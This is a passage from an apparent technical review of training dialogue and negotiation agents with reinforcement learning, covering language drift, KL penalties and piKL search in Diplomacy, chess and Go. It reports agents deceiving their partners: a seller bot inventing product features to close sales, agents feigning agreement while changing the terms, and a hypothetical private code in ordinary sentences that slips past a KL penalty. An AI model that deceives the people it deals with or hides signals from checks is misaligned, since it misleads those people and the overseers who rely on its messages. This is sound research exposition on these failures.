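An expert has to list hand-written acts. Yarats and Lewis instead had a network sort the messages in Deal or No Deal by their effect on the rest of the conversation. Changing "one" to "two" in a message can change the deal it proposes, and two messages with almost no words in common can propose the same one.

The network assigns each message to one of 50 groups, then predicts the next message and the likely final deal from the group labels alone. During training, the procedure tries all 50 groups for each message and keeps the one that gives the best predictions, so messages with similar consequences end up together. With two books, a hat and two balls available, one group contained the same proposal in different words, once as "i would like the hat and 1 book" and once as an offer of one book and both balls from a player who refused to give up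 the hat.

Yarats and Lewis then trained two more components on the human conversations. The first picks a group based on the conversation and the player's private values. The second turns that group into a sentence that fits the conversation. The second component doesn't receive the private values, so it depends on the group to determine what to ask for. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the first component.

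The groups helped even before any training on reward. Against the same word-by-word opponent, an imitation agent using groups averaged 6.75 points, while a word-by-word imitation agent averaged 5.33. The grouped agent also had slightly better perplexity, at 5.24 compared with 5.47. Some of the 2017 agents' weak bargaining therefore came from poor imitation, which could be fixed without training for points. Grouping probably helped because it pools the many possible phrasings of a counter-offer. In 1,000 conversations between the grouped agent and a stronger word-level baseline, the grouped agent sent generic messages such as "deal" or "ok" 245 times, compared with 815 for the baseline.

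Grouping messages also improves rollouts. If ten candidate messages all make the same offer in different words, choosing between them achieves little, so Yarats and Lewis drew each candidate from a different group. Against an opponent without rollouts, this raised the average score to 8.4, from 7.8 with ordinary rollouts.

In simulated negotiations, training all the parameters with reinforcement learning earned high rewards but made the language worse. Training only the choice of group raised rewards while perplexity stayed close to its starting level. The agent trained this way repeated a message in 1% of conversations, compared with 12% for an agent whose word-level training mixed reward with imitation.

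The results with people were less clear-cut. Workers on Mechanical Turk held 1,415 conversations with the agents or one another and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Word-by-word: score | Word-by-word: language | Groups: score | Groups: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.30 | 3.56 | 5.42 | 3.68 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 7.45 | 3.55 |

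Human players scored 6.64 and received 3.85 for language. The grouped agents did better in every row, but they already led in language after imitation, and reinforcement learning did not widen that lead. These ratings suggest that groups help an agent write well, but are weak evidence that groups keep reinforcement learning from making its writing worse. Yarats and Lewis give no agreement rates for these conversations, so it is hard to tell whether higher scores came with more walkouts, as they did in the 2017 tests.

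*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) gives stronger evidence that choosing a strategy first protects an agent's language. Its word-level agent kept the safeguard that He and colleagues had left out, with one imitation update for every four reward updates. The code-based agent learned its own code for messages, with ten variables of 20 possible values each, and reward changed only the choice of code. Against a simulated partner on Deal or No Deal, the word-level agent scored 7.61 points and the code-based agent 7.27. The word-level agent's perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and it used only five distinct replies across all the test scenarios. It had learned that the simulated partner would yield if it kept insisting on the hat and ball. The code-based agent's perplexity rose only from 5.35 to 6.14, and its distinct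 replies increased from 58 to 202. It therefore preserved most of its language while scoring about a third of a point less than the word-level agent, though no people took part in this test.

The component that generated the code-based agent's sentences did not change during reward training, so the rise in the agent's perplexity must come from different decisions about what to say. However, freezing that component doesn't guarantee good English. Reinforcement learning was unstable when Zhao and colleagues used continuous codes, and they suspected that it was producing codes that had not appeared in the component's training.

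### Strategies the acts cannot express

An agent that plans in dialogue acts can only learn strategies that those acts can express. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) uses five acts for the game Deal or No Deal: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. There is no act for asking which objects the other player values, so an agent can't learn to ask, though it can still infer this from offers.

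Adding acts helps, but someone has to anticipate each one, and Zhao and colleagues argue that hand-written acts can cover only simple domains. Learned groups avoid this work but lose the readable labels that let He and colleagues add rules. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) drops the act vocabulary. On CraigslistBargain, its language model generates five replies, the system pairs each with five possible prices, and a component trained on recorded human negotiations scores the 25 combinations. The agent can therefore use any sales pitch that the language model generates.

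Large language models have made the wording much more flexible, but some planners still choose from a fixed list. *FishBargain* (2025), a selling agent for a second-hand marketplace, chooses among predefined actions. It also picks a persuasive technique, such as humour or stressing an item's quality, at random from a separate list. The planner in *UP-NRPA* (2026), also tested on CraigslistBargain, selects from a fixed set of strategies, each with a prepared instruction in English. *EPO* (2025) loosens the restriction by training one language model to devise strategies while a second, frozen model acts and speaks. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to training a single model end to end, so that it can learn persuasion and strategy together.

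A price-only vocabulary loses more when more of the bargaining happens in the words. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a language model for profit in a game where each side sends a price and a message every round. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, the trained buyer pushed prices down by about 22% of the available gain, but only about 1% when messages were suppressed. A trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed far fewer deals. The buyer's strategy therefore depended almost entirely on the messages, which counter(245) leaves out.

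### Clear sentences, bad offers

Negotiating in acts does not ensure that an agent makes fair offers. Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained for reward kept making the same unfair proposals, even though they negotiated only in acts and had no language that training could degrade. Adding imitation to the training could make them too willing to compromise. The researchers instead updated the practice partner during training. Whenever the learner did something unfamiliar, an expert program, an imitation agent trained on better data, showed the partner how to respond, so that repeating unfair proposals would stop working. This produced higher scores and more Pareto-optimal deals, both in simulation and with people.

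A fluent offer can also be misleading. The 2017 agents tended to signal agreement while changing the terms. Yarats and Lewis still saw this behaviour, but only in models that used rollouts.

The sentence writer can also invent facts. In one conversation that Verma and colleagues print, their agent tells a human buyer that the phone it is selling comes with a charger and is a month old. The advertisement says only that the phone is in great condition, has no scratches and is for sale because the owner upgraded. The reward depended on the sale price and on whether the buyer accepted, so a false selling point that helped close the sale would score as well as a true one. In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022) added a separate mechanism to limit falsehoods by their seller agents.

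Reading the messages may not reveal the problem. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a model wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries before and after it was trained to seek profit, but after training its offers went past the other side's limit.

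## Experiments that measured language drift and tried to stop it

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because outsiders can't check what a message was meant to convey, and often the agent's designers can't either. An agent that asks for a hat may want it or may be bluffing. Between 2019 and 2021 several research groups studied drift in cooperative tasks instead, where they could compare each message with a correct translation, a picture or an action in a game.

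The players in these tasks share a reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. The results therefore apply best to the kind of drift Facebook saw in 2017, when two learning agents adapted to each other. They are weaker evidence about bluffing and stubbornness, which can help an agent in a negotiation even when every sentence is clear.

### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela set up a game for two translation programs. A sender turns a French sentence into English, and a receiver, which is given only the English, turns it into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English can change into anything the receiver can decode.

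Both programs first learned from ordinary translations of talks. The researchers then trained them together on about 30,000 picture captions in all three languages. The receiver learned to give the correct German caption a higher probability, and the sender's reward was the logarithm of that probability. The researchers compared the sender's English messages with the English captions to see how the messages had changed. They scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

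They tested two additional rewards for the sender. A fluency reward was higher when a separate language model gave the message a high probability. A grounding reward was higher when a model that matches captions to pictures linked the message to the right picture.

| Training | German (task) | English (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Only the receiver learns | 22.4 | 27.2 |
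| Both learn, no added reward | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Grounding only | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Fluency, from Wikipedia text | 26.9 | 21.6 |
| Fluency, from Wikipedia text, and grounding | 27.9 | 23.7 |
| Fluency, from picture captions | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| Fluency, from picture captions, and grounding | 27.9 | 26.2 |

Without an added reward, the German output improved while the sender's English lost more than half its score. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The receiver still produced the German word for "man". One sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

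The fluency reward mainly restored grammar. When the human translation contained a determiner such as "the", the sender trained without added rewards used the same word 57% of the time, and the fluency reward raised this to 72%. The rate for nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and the rate for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the caption about the old man, the sender with the fluency reward wrote a readable sentence but left out the colour of the jacket. Adding grounding brought back the colour and raised the rates to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives.

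The case for grounding is weaker when judged by BLEU alone, because grounding added only one or two points to the English score. The choice of text for the language model mattered more. A fluency reward learned from captions scored higher without pictures (25.1) than one learned from Wikipedia did with them (23.7), presumably because a model of captions also captures what people tend to mention in them. But fluency was a poor guide to meaning. The sender with only the fluency reward wrote English that a language model rated as slightly more probable than the grounded sender's, even though that English matched the human translations less well.

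Neither reward reduced task performance, and both improved the German. The receiver had already been trained on English, so it probably handled English better than garbled text. The same rewards may reduce performance in negotiation, where an agent can earn more by behaving in ways that people don't. A negotiation also has no picture to check messages against. The nearest equivalent might be a frozen model that infers the offer from each message and compares it with the division the agent later enters. This would detect an agent that used "ball" to mean "hat", but it would miss one that feigned interest in the ball and dropped the demand before the deal.

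### Teachers and students

Lu and colleagues used the same game to test seeded iterated learning, which needs neither pictures nor a fluency reward. It starts with a sender and receiver that have learned from human translations, called the students, and repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task reward for 4,000 steps, during which their English starts to drift.
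3. Have the teacher sender translate French sentences into English, always taking its most probable next word.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver for 300 steps to understand it.

Lu and colleagues kept the imitation phase short because a student that trains briefly tends to learn the regular patterns in the teacher's English before its oddities, so less of the drift passes on. They took the idea from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with reward training alone, the English score dropped sharply.

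They compared the method with reward training alone and with reward training that mixed in human translations, much as Lewis and colleagues did in 2017. The last column below gives the share of messages that let a separate model pick the right picture out of 20.

| Training | German | English | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
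| Reward only, message length capped | 26.9 | 23.4 | 18.9% |
| Human data mixed in, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Human data mixed in, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Human data mixed in, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept English at its starting level. Mixing in human data at a weight of 1 did as well on English and scored only 0.9 points lower on German. The weight mattered, since 0.1 let the English drift and 5 lowered the German score by about three points. Forbidding messages longer than the French sentence recovered much of the lost English score, which suggests that a good part of the measured drift was padding.

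Preventing drift keeps the English only as good as it was at the start. For a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, the trained student wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. People preferred the student's version to the original translator's 60% of the time when they could see the French, but preferred the original 59% of the time when they couldn't, and neither difference was statistically significant. With the French hidden, they preferred a human caption to the student's in 98% of comparisons.

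A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found a weakness in each method. When human data was mixed in, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. Giving the human data more weight only delayed the collapse. It came just as the reward and the human data began pushing the sender's parameters in opposite directions, possibly because the human data came from talks and the task used captions. With seeded iterated learning, the score didn't collapse, but the senders gave human sentences a lower probability. Mixing human data into the teacher's training, while the student still imitated only the teacher, avoided the collapse and gave the highest final English score.

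The 2017 negotiation agents trained for only a few thousand conversations, probably too few for a late collapse of this kind to appear. But their human data came from the same game as the reward, so the data and the reward may have conflicted less.

### Choosing among a frozen model's sentences

In the picture game described earlier, Lazaridou and colleagues started every speaker from a captioner, a model trained to describe a picture. They then compared ways of adapting it to the game, in which a listener has to tell the target picture from a similar one. For each speaker, the table gives the share of correct choices made by the listener that trained with it and by people.

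| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captioner retrained on reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captioning trained together, low weight on captioning | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Reward and captioning trained together, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Frozen captioner, best method of choosing a sentence | 0.83 | 0.86 |

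Whenever the reward could change the captioner itself, people understood the resulting speaker less well than they did the original captioner, even though each of these speakers did better with the trained listener.

The most successful speaker kept the captioner frozen and used the reward to train only a second component. The captioner generated 20 candidate sentences from the target picture. The second component used both pictures to estimate how likely a listener would be to pick the target after reading each sentence. It combined this estimate with the probability that the captioner gave the sentence, and the speaker sent the sentence with the highest combined score.

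This worked well because the captioner could already write fluent and mostly accurate descriptions. It lacked only information about the other picture, which it needed to pick the details worth mentioning. Choosing among 20 sentences is also much easier to learn by trial and error than choosing among 2,685 words at every step.

But the agent can't learn to send anything the frozen model doesn't propose. If none of the 20 sentences mentions the one detail that separates the pictures, rewards can't teach the agent to mention it. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to do poorly with a more general language model such as GPT-2, whose sentences might not fit the situation. A negotiator built this way would similarly miss trades that people rarely suggest.

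Freezing the captioner doesn't completely prevent words from changing meaning either. The speaker that used "tree" for the ground had a frozen captioner, but its second component didn't use the captioner's probabilities. The captioner presumably wrote occasional wrong sentences, and the second component learned to pick them.

### One listener for several tasks

Giving the listener more than one task can also limit drift in meaning. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied pairs of agents, an instructor that gives orders in English and an executor that carries them out. They began with a game small enough to analyse exactly. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. The correct button is red for a triangle and blue for a square.

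Let a be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and e the probability that the executor pushes the button named. Reward training changes a in proportion to e − ½, and e in proportion to a − ½. Suppose e starts at 0.6, so the executor usually follows the instruction, but a starts at 0.3, so the instructor usually names the wrong button. At first a rises, because e − ½ is 0.1, but e falls faster, because a − ½ is −0.2. As a result, e drops below ½ before a can rise above it, and both then fall to zero. "Push red" now means "push blue", and the pair succeeds every time. Jacob and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a + e starts below 1.

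They then added a second game with the correct buttons swapped. It has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits as the first, but the two games share one executor. The second instructor also says "push red" for a triangle only 30% of the time, so in its game it names the correct button 70% of the time. It therefore pushes e up with a force of 0.2, which exactly cancels the first instructor's effect. While the executor doesn't change, each instructor learns to use the words as the executor understands them, and then both push the executor towards the literal meaning. The proof shows that the meanings can't flip in this setting if the executor starts out more literal than not and the instructors start out identical.

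Real tasks are rarely exact opposites, so Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common orders that people had written, which ruled out bad grammar, so only the orders' meanings could drift. In the multitask version, one executor followed orders from three instructors, each playing under rules that made different units strong.

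The multitask pair won 76.5% of games under the original rules, compared with 65.7% for the single-task pair, which was trained on those rules alone. When the researchers replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate people, the multitask executor won 60.7% of games and the single-task executor won 48.4%. They count this as evidence of less drift, but both executors' win rates fell by similar amounts (15.8 and 17.3 points), so much of the gap may reflect a better executor in general.

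Drift was also measured more directly, by comparing the units executors built with those named in the orders. The probability of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. This was a drop of about a third, but drift was still considerable. The word that drifted most was "swordman", which executors sometimes treated as "spearman". Spearmen were slightly stronger under the original rules, so misreading the order helped to win games.

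For negotiation, this suggests training an agent with many partners with different goals. Changing the values of the objects is not enough by itself. Deal or No Deal did that in every conversation, and the language of two agents that learned together still drifted.

### A penalty on every word

The remaining safeguard is the KL penalty, which Lazaridou and colleagues had tried with limited success. It keeps a frozen copy of the human-trained language model, the anchor policy, and subtracts a charge from the reward for each word the agent writes:

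R = r − β · log(π / p)

Here r is the task reward, π is the probability the agent gives to the word, and p is the probability the frozen model gives to it in the same context. The constant β is the anchor strength, which the Diplomacy researchers write as λ. If β is 0.1 and the agent gives a word a probability of 0.5 where the frozen model gives it 0.05, the penalty is 0.1 · ln 10, or about 0.23. If the frozen model gives it 0.4, the penalty is about 0.02. The penalty becomes a small bonus when the agent gives a word a lower probability than the frozen model does, but on average it equals β times the KL divergence of the agent from the frozen model, which is never negative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same formula to whole passages, which is equivalent to adding up the penalties for their words.

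Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the penalty to train chatbots for open-ended conversation. The rewards included cheerful replies from the user, longer conversations, typed laughter and the bot's own questions. The bots learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier bots, without holding new conversations. The penalty was especially useful here because a bot trained this way must estimate the value of sentences that nobody has tried, and if it simply maximises its estimates, it will favour the sentences whose value it has overestimated most.

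Without the penalty, a bot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words, with lines such as "where did you say to me?". People rated it 2.36 out of 7 for fluency and 1.87 for quality. A comparable bot with the penalty scored 3.24 and 2.38 and wrote politely and cheerfully. However, Jaques and colleagues note in a footnote that reward training drew more positive reactions from users than the original language model did, but no better quality ratings. The penalty thus prevented most of the damage from reward training but did not improve the conversations beyond the original model's. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with about three times as much data and 80 new raters, and again got better ratings than an earlier method of learning from fixed data.

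The penalty detects garbled text well because a frozen language model assigns such text a very low probability. In the picture game, the penalty raised the average log probability of a message from −442 to −11.8, close to the original captioner's −8.6. But people understood the speaker trained with the penalty less well than the captioner (0.69 compared with 0.78).

Changes of meaning are harder to catch, and catching them depends largely on the frozen model's input. If the input includes the picture, calling a child a "punk" will incur a large penalty. But an order to build swordmen is normal text, so a model given only the preceding words can't detect that the executor will build spearmen instead.

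In either case, a private code made of ordinary sentences incurs only a small penalty. Suppose a negotiator can ask for a hat in two equally natural ways, and it starts using one when it is willing to settle for less and the other when it isn't. In each situation, the probability of the chosen phrase rises from 0.5 to 1, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 points in a game where a deal can be worth 10. The partner incurs no penalty for learning the code, because the penalty covers only the words the agent writes. Freezing the partner would prevent it from learning the code, so freezing remains useful even with a KL penalty.

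The penalty is still common in language-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typical when developers train a model on human preferences, with the reward usually given at the end of a response and the penalty spread over its words. Drift also remains a problem, as Sullivan and Koller found in reasoning models.

In a negotiation, a penalty for departing from human wording also makes the agent bargain more like a human, as the imitation updates did in 2017. The penalty applies to a polite refusal of an offer most people would accept, just as it applies to bad English. In Diplomacy, moves are separate from messages, so researchers could apply the KL penalty to moves alone, as they did in a method called piKL.

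## piKL: planning with a penalty for leaving human play

piKL applies the KL penalty while an agent plans its next move, not while it trains. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it for no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages. (Athul Paul Jacob had also led the multitask study of drifting instructions.) The agent starts with a frozen network that imitates human players. On each turn it looks for orders that should score better than that network's choices, and it subtracts a charge for departing from what people would probably do. Earlier game-playing programs had used similar penalties during training. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, used one to help it explore and to keep its strategies varied. Jacob and colleagues used theirs to make the agent play more like people.

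### Planning when everyone moves at once

Diplomacy players give their orders simultaneously, so an agent can't plan as a chess program does, by examining a move, then the best reply, then the reply to that. The agent's best orders depend on orders it hasn't seen, from players who face the same difficulty. There are also far too many options to check. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units can choose among nearly 12 million sets of orders.

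To keep the problem manageable, an imitation network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, and a value network estimates how each player would score if all seven submitted a particular combination of orders. The search looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value network for everything after that. The agent was trained without reinforcement learning. The imitation network learned from human games, and the value network learned from human games and from continuations in which an imitation network played the next few turns.

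The agent chooses among the 30 sets by simulating the coming turn hundreds of times with an older algorithm called Hedge. In each round, all seven simulated players pick a set of orders. Each player then calculates what each of its options would have scored against the other six players' picks, and adds the score to that option's running total. Options with higher totals get exponentially more probability in the next round, so the simulated players keep adapting to one another.

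Hedge sets probabilities using only the score. If one option scores slightly better round after round, Hedge eventually puts almost all the probability on it, even if no human would play it.

### Adding the penalty

piKL changes what each simulated player is trying to maximise:

U = u(π, others) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the player's expected score when it follows policy π and the others follow theirs. The anchor policy τ gives the imitation network's probabilities for that player, and D is the KL divergence of π from τ. The anchor strength λ sets how much score the player must gain to justify each nat of divergence. This works like the per-word penalty on language models, except that it applies to a whole set of orders. Importantly, all seven simulated players are subject to it.

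In each round, a player computes its policy from a formula that mixes estimated value with the logarithm of the human probability. Bakhtin and colleagues give a tidy version of it in their 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy:

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

The symbol ∝ means the player scales the results so they add up to 1. Q(a) is the average score that option a would have earned in the rounds so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This is ordinary Hedge when λ is zero, but when λ is very large, Q has little effect and the player copies the anchor.

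The agent's whole decision runs as follows:

1. Each simulated player computes its policy from the formula and draws a set of orders.
2. Each player updates Q for all its options, using the orders that the other six drew.
3. They repeat this for 512 rounds.
4. The agent averages its own policies from all the rounds and draws its real orders from the average.

The algorithm averages policies across rounds because the policy from any single round can be unreliable. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep adapting to each other may cycle through rock, paper and scissors. A player's policy in any one round is easy to beat, but its average over many rounds approaches playing each move a third of the time, which is hard to beat. Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that in two-player zero-sum games the penalty stops this cycling, so both the policies and their averages converge.

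### A worked example

The effect of λ is easiest to see if the other players' policies stay fixed, so that the values don't change from round to round. After many rounds κ becomes negligible, and the formula simplifies to:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose the agent has three possible moves. People nearly always choose the first, but the third is worth twice as much.

| | Human policy | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
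|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.001 |
| Second move | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.012 |
| Third move | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.987 |
| Expected score | 0.115 | – | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.199 |
| Divergence from people (nats) | 0 | – | 0.0003 | 0.046 | 2.90 |

For λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 · e¹, 0.25 · e^1.4 and 0.05 · e², or about 1.90, 1.01 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 3.29, gives the probabilities in the table.

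At this setting the agent still plays the best move only 11% of the time. Always playing that move would score 0.20, but the divergence from human play would be ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The penalty would then be 0.30, for a net score of −0.10. Copying people exactly would score 0.115 with no penalty, and the mixture in the table scores about 0.119 after the penalty. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for always playing the best move would be only 0.03, so the agent plays it almost every time.

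λ can also be read as a difference in score. If one move is worth λ more than another, the penalised policy multiplies the human odds between them by e, or about 2.7. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so with λ at 0.1 a move has to be worth ten percentage points more to get that boost. With λ at 0.001, a tenth of a point is enough, and a full point multiplies the odds by about 22,000. In the example, people prefer the first move to the third by 14 to 1, and the third overtakes it once λ falls below about 0.038.

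### Moves that no setting allows

For any λ above zero, piKL never plays a move that the human model gives zero probability, however valuable the move is, because piKL multiplies the human model's probability by a factor based on the move's value.

Neural networks rarely give a move a probability of exactly zero, but the list of candidates has the same effect, because the search ignores any set of orders outside the 30 or so that the imitation network proposes. Jacob and colleagues used the same list for the search without a penalty, so even their "unregularized" agents chose only among moves to which the imitation network gave a fairly high probability. The frozen captioner in the picture game imposed the same kind of limit. The Diplomacy experiments therefore compare search that is partly tied to human play with search that is tied to it more strongly.

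### What the theory guarantees

Jacob and colleagues proved a limit on how far the agent's averaged policy can be from the anchor after T rounds:

D(average π ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + D_max)

D_max is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible rewards. R is the player's regret, which is how much better it would have done over the T rounds by always using the best single policy in hindsight, with the penalty included. With a suitable learning rate, regret per round approaches zero as T grows and the limit approaches D_max/λ, so doubling λ halves the limit.

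A player can always copy the anchor and incur no penalty, so it will depart only if the extra score at least equals the penalty, which is λ times the divergence. The extra score can't exceed D_max, so the penalty can't either.

The limit is loose, though. In the worked example, the values differ by at most 0.10, so at λ = 0.1 the limit on divergence is 1 nat, while the actual divergence is 0.046. With Diplomacy scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, but no policy could diverge by more than 6.9 nats if every candidate has a human probability of at least one in a thousand. The theorem confirms that a larger λ pulls the agent towards human play, but experiments are needed to measure how human the agent is at a useful setting.

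Jacob and colleagues also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the simulated players' averaged policies converge to a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. At that equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, taking into account the penalty for leaving its own anchor.

Under the original score, which runs from 0 to 1, this is only an approximate equilibrium. A player could gain up to λ · ln(1/p) by switching, where p is the smallest probability its anchor gives to any option. If p is one in a thousand, the gain is at most 0.007 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.1 it could be as much as 0.69, so the bound guarantees very little.

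The quantal response equilibrium is a related idea from economics, in which people make mistakes but make worse ones less often. piKL reproduces this when the anchor gives every move the same probability. With a human anchor, the mistakes it predicts are the ones people tend to make.

Diplomacy has seven players, so the Nash result doesn't cover it. Each simulated player's regret still falls to zero, meaning that none of them could have done noticeably better over the rounds by sticking to one policy. This doesn't guarantee a good result against six real opponents, who may play quite differently from the simulated ones.

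### Results in no-press Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues measured resemblance to people by checking how often each policy's most probable order for a unit matched the human's, using 226 recorded human games that the imitation network hadn't trained on. They measured strength in two ways. In the first, one agent played against six copies of the imitation policy, in 700 games per setting. In the second, they drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, which included older imitation and search programs. The table also shows how RMBot, a search agent without a penalty, did in the same pool.

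| λ | Score against six imitation agents | Score in mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (Hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did, for both weak and strong players. Jacob and colleagues report that it scored 1.4 times as high as imitation, though its 21.1% score is closer to 1.5 times an even share of 14.3%. A little planning therefore made the agent noticeably stronger without making it measurably less like human players.

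At λ = 0.001, piKL beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, according to the paper's text. In the detailed results, the score gap is nearer six percentage points, well outside the margin of error. Agents trained by self-play were much worse at predicting people, and DORA, which used no human data, matched only 29.1% of their orders.

The evidence from the mixed pool is weaker. piKL scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for RMBot and 7.9% for the imitation policy. The lead over imitation is large, but the lead over RMBot is only 1.6 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. λ = 0.001 was also the best of five settings, which biases its score slightly upward. It is safer to conclude that the mild penalty did not hurt performance in the pool than that it improved it.

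The larger advantage in the first test may be partly due to the opponents. All six were copies of the imitation policy that piKL uses as its anchor, so piKL's assumption that other players resemble the anchor was especially accurate.

### Why a mild penalty can raise the score

The penalty on the agent's choices helps it win, most likely because the penalty also applies to the simulated opponents and so improves the agent's forecast of what the real ones will do.

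Suppose a neighbour can go left or right, and people in that position go left 80% of the time. The agent can attack, which scores 0.30 if the neighbour goes left and 0.10 if it goes right, or defend, which scores 0.15 and 0.25. Against people, attacking averages 0.26 and defending 0.17. But if the value network rates going right as better for the neighbour by even 0.001, unpenalised search will, given enough rounds, predict that the neighbour always goes right, so the agent will defend.

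With λ at 0.001, that small difference multiplies the human odds by only e, so the forecast probability of going right rises from 20% to about 40%. Attacking is still better, at 0.22 against 0.19, and the agent can choose to attack almost every time because the gain of 0.03 is thirty times λ. The penalty is weak enough to let the agent make a clearly better move, but strong enough to stop it from assuming that everyone else will respond to tiny differences in value, some of which will be errors in the value network.

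An experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, supports this kind of explanation by showing the value of being predictable to a partner. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games and added penalised search, which assumed that the partner would follow the imitation policy. That assumption was correct when only one player searched, and a mild penalty raised the average score only from 20.6 to 21.2 out of 25. When both players searched, each departed from the imitation policy, so the assumption no longer held. The same penalty then raised the score from 20.2 to 23.1, because it kept both players close enough to human play that each could roughly predict the other.

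The Diplomacy experiment can't separate these effects because it used the same λ for the agent's own policy and for its model of the other players' policies. In later work, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the agent a smaller λ than it typically assumed for other players.

### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method in strong programs, instead of piKL. The search explores promising sequences of moves, guided by estimated values and a policy network's suggestions. Other researchers had already shown that this amounts to maximising value with a KL penalty for departing from the policy network, although the divergence runs in the opposite direction to piKL's. The setting c_puct controls the strength of the penalty, as λ does in piKL. Jacob and colleagues used a human-imitation network as the policy network and tried different values of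 c_puct, with 50 simulated sequences per move.

The chess column below uses Maia1900, an imitation network trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess. The Go network learned from about 73,000 professional games.

| c_puct | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: wins against imitation | Go: human moves predicted | Go: wins against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
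| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Search made the networks much stronger and also better at predicting people's moves. This makes sense if people plan and an imitation network without search can't fully reproduce the results of their planning. The improvement in prediction was larger for higher-rated chess players and in slower games, which fits this explanation. For players rated 1900 to 1999, it grew from about 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to around 2 points in the slowest ones.

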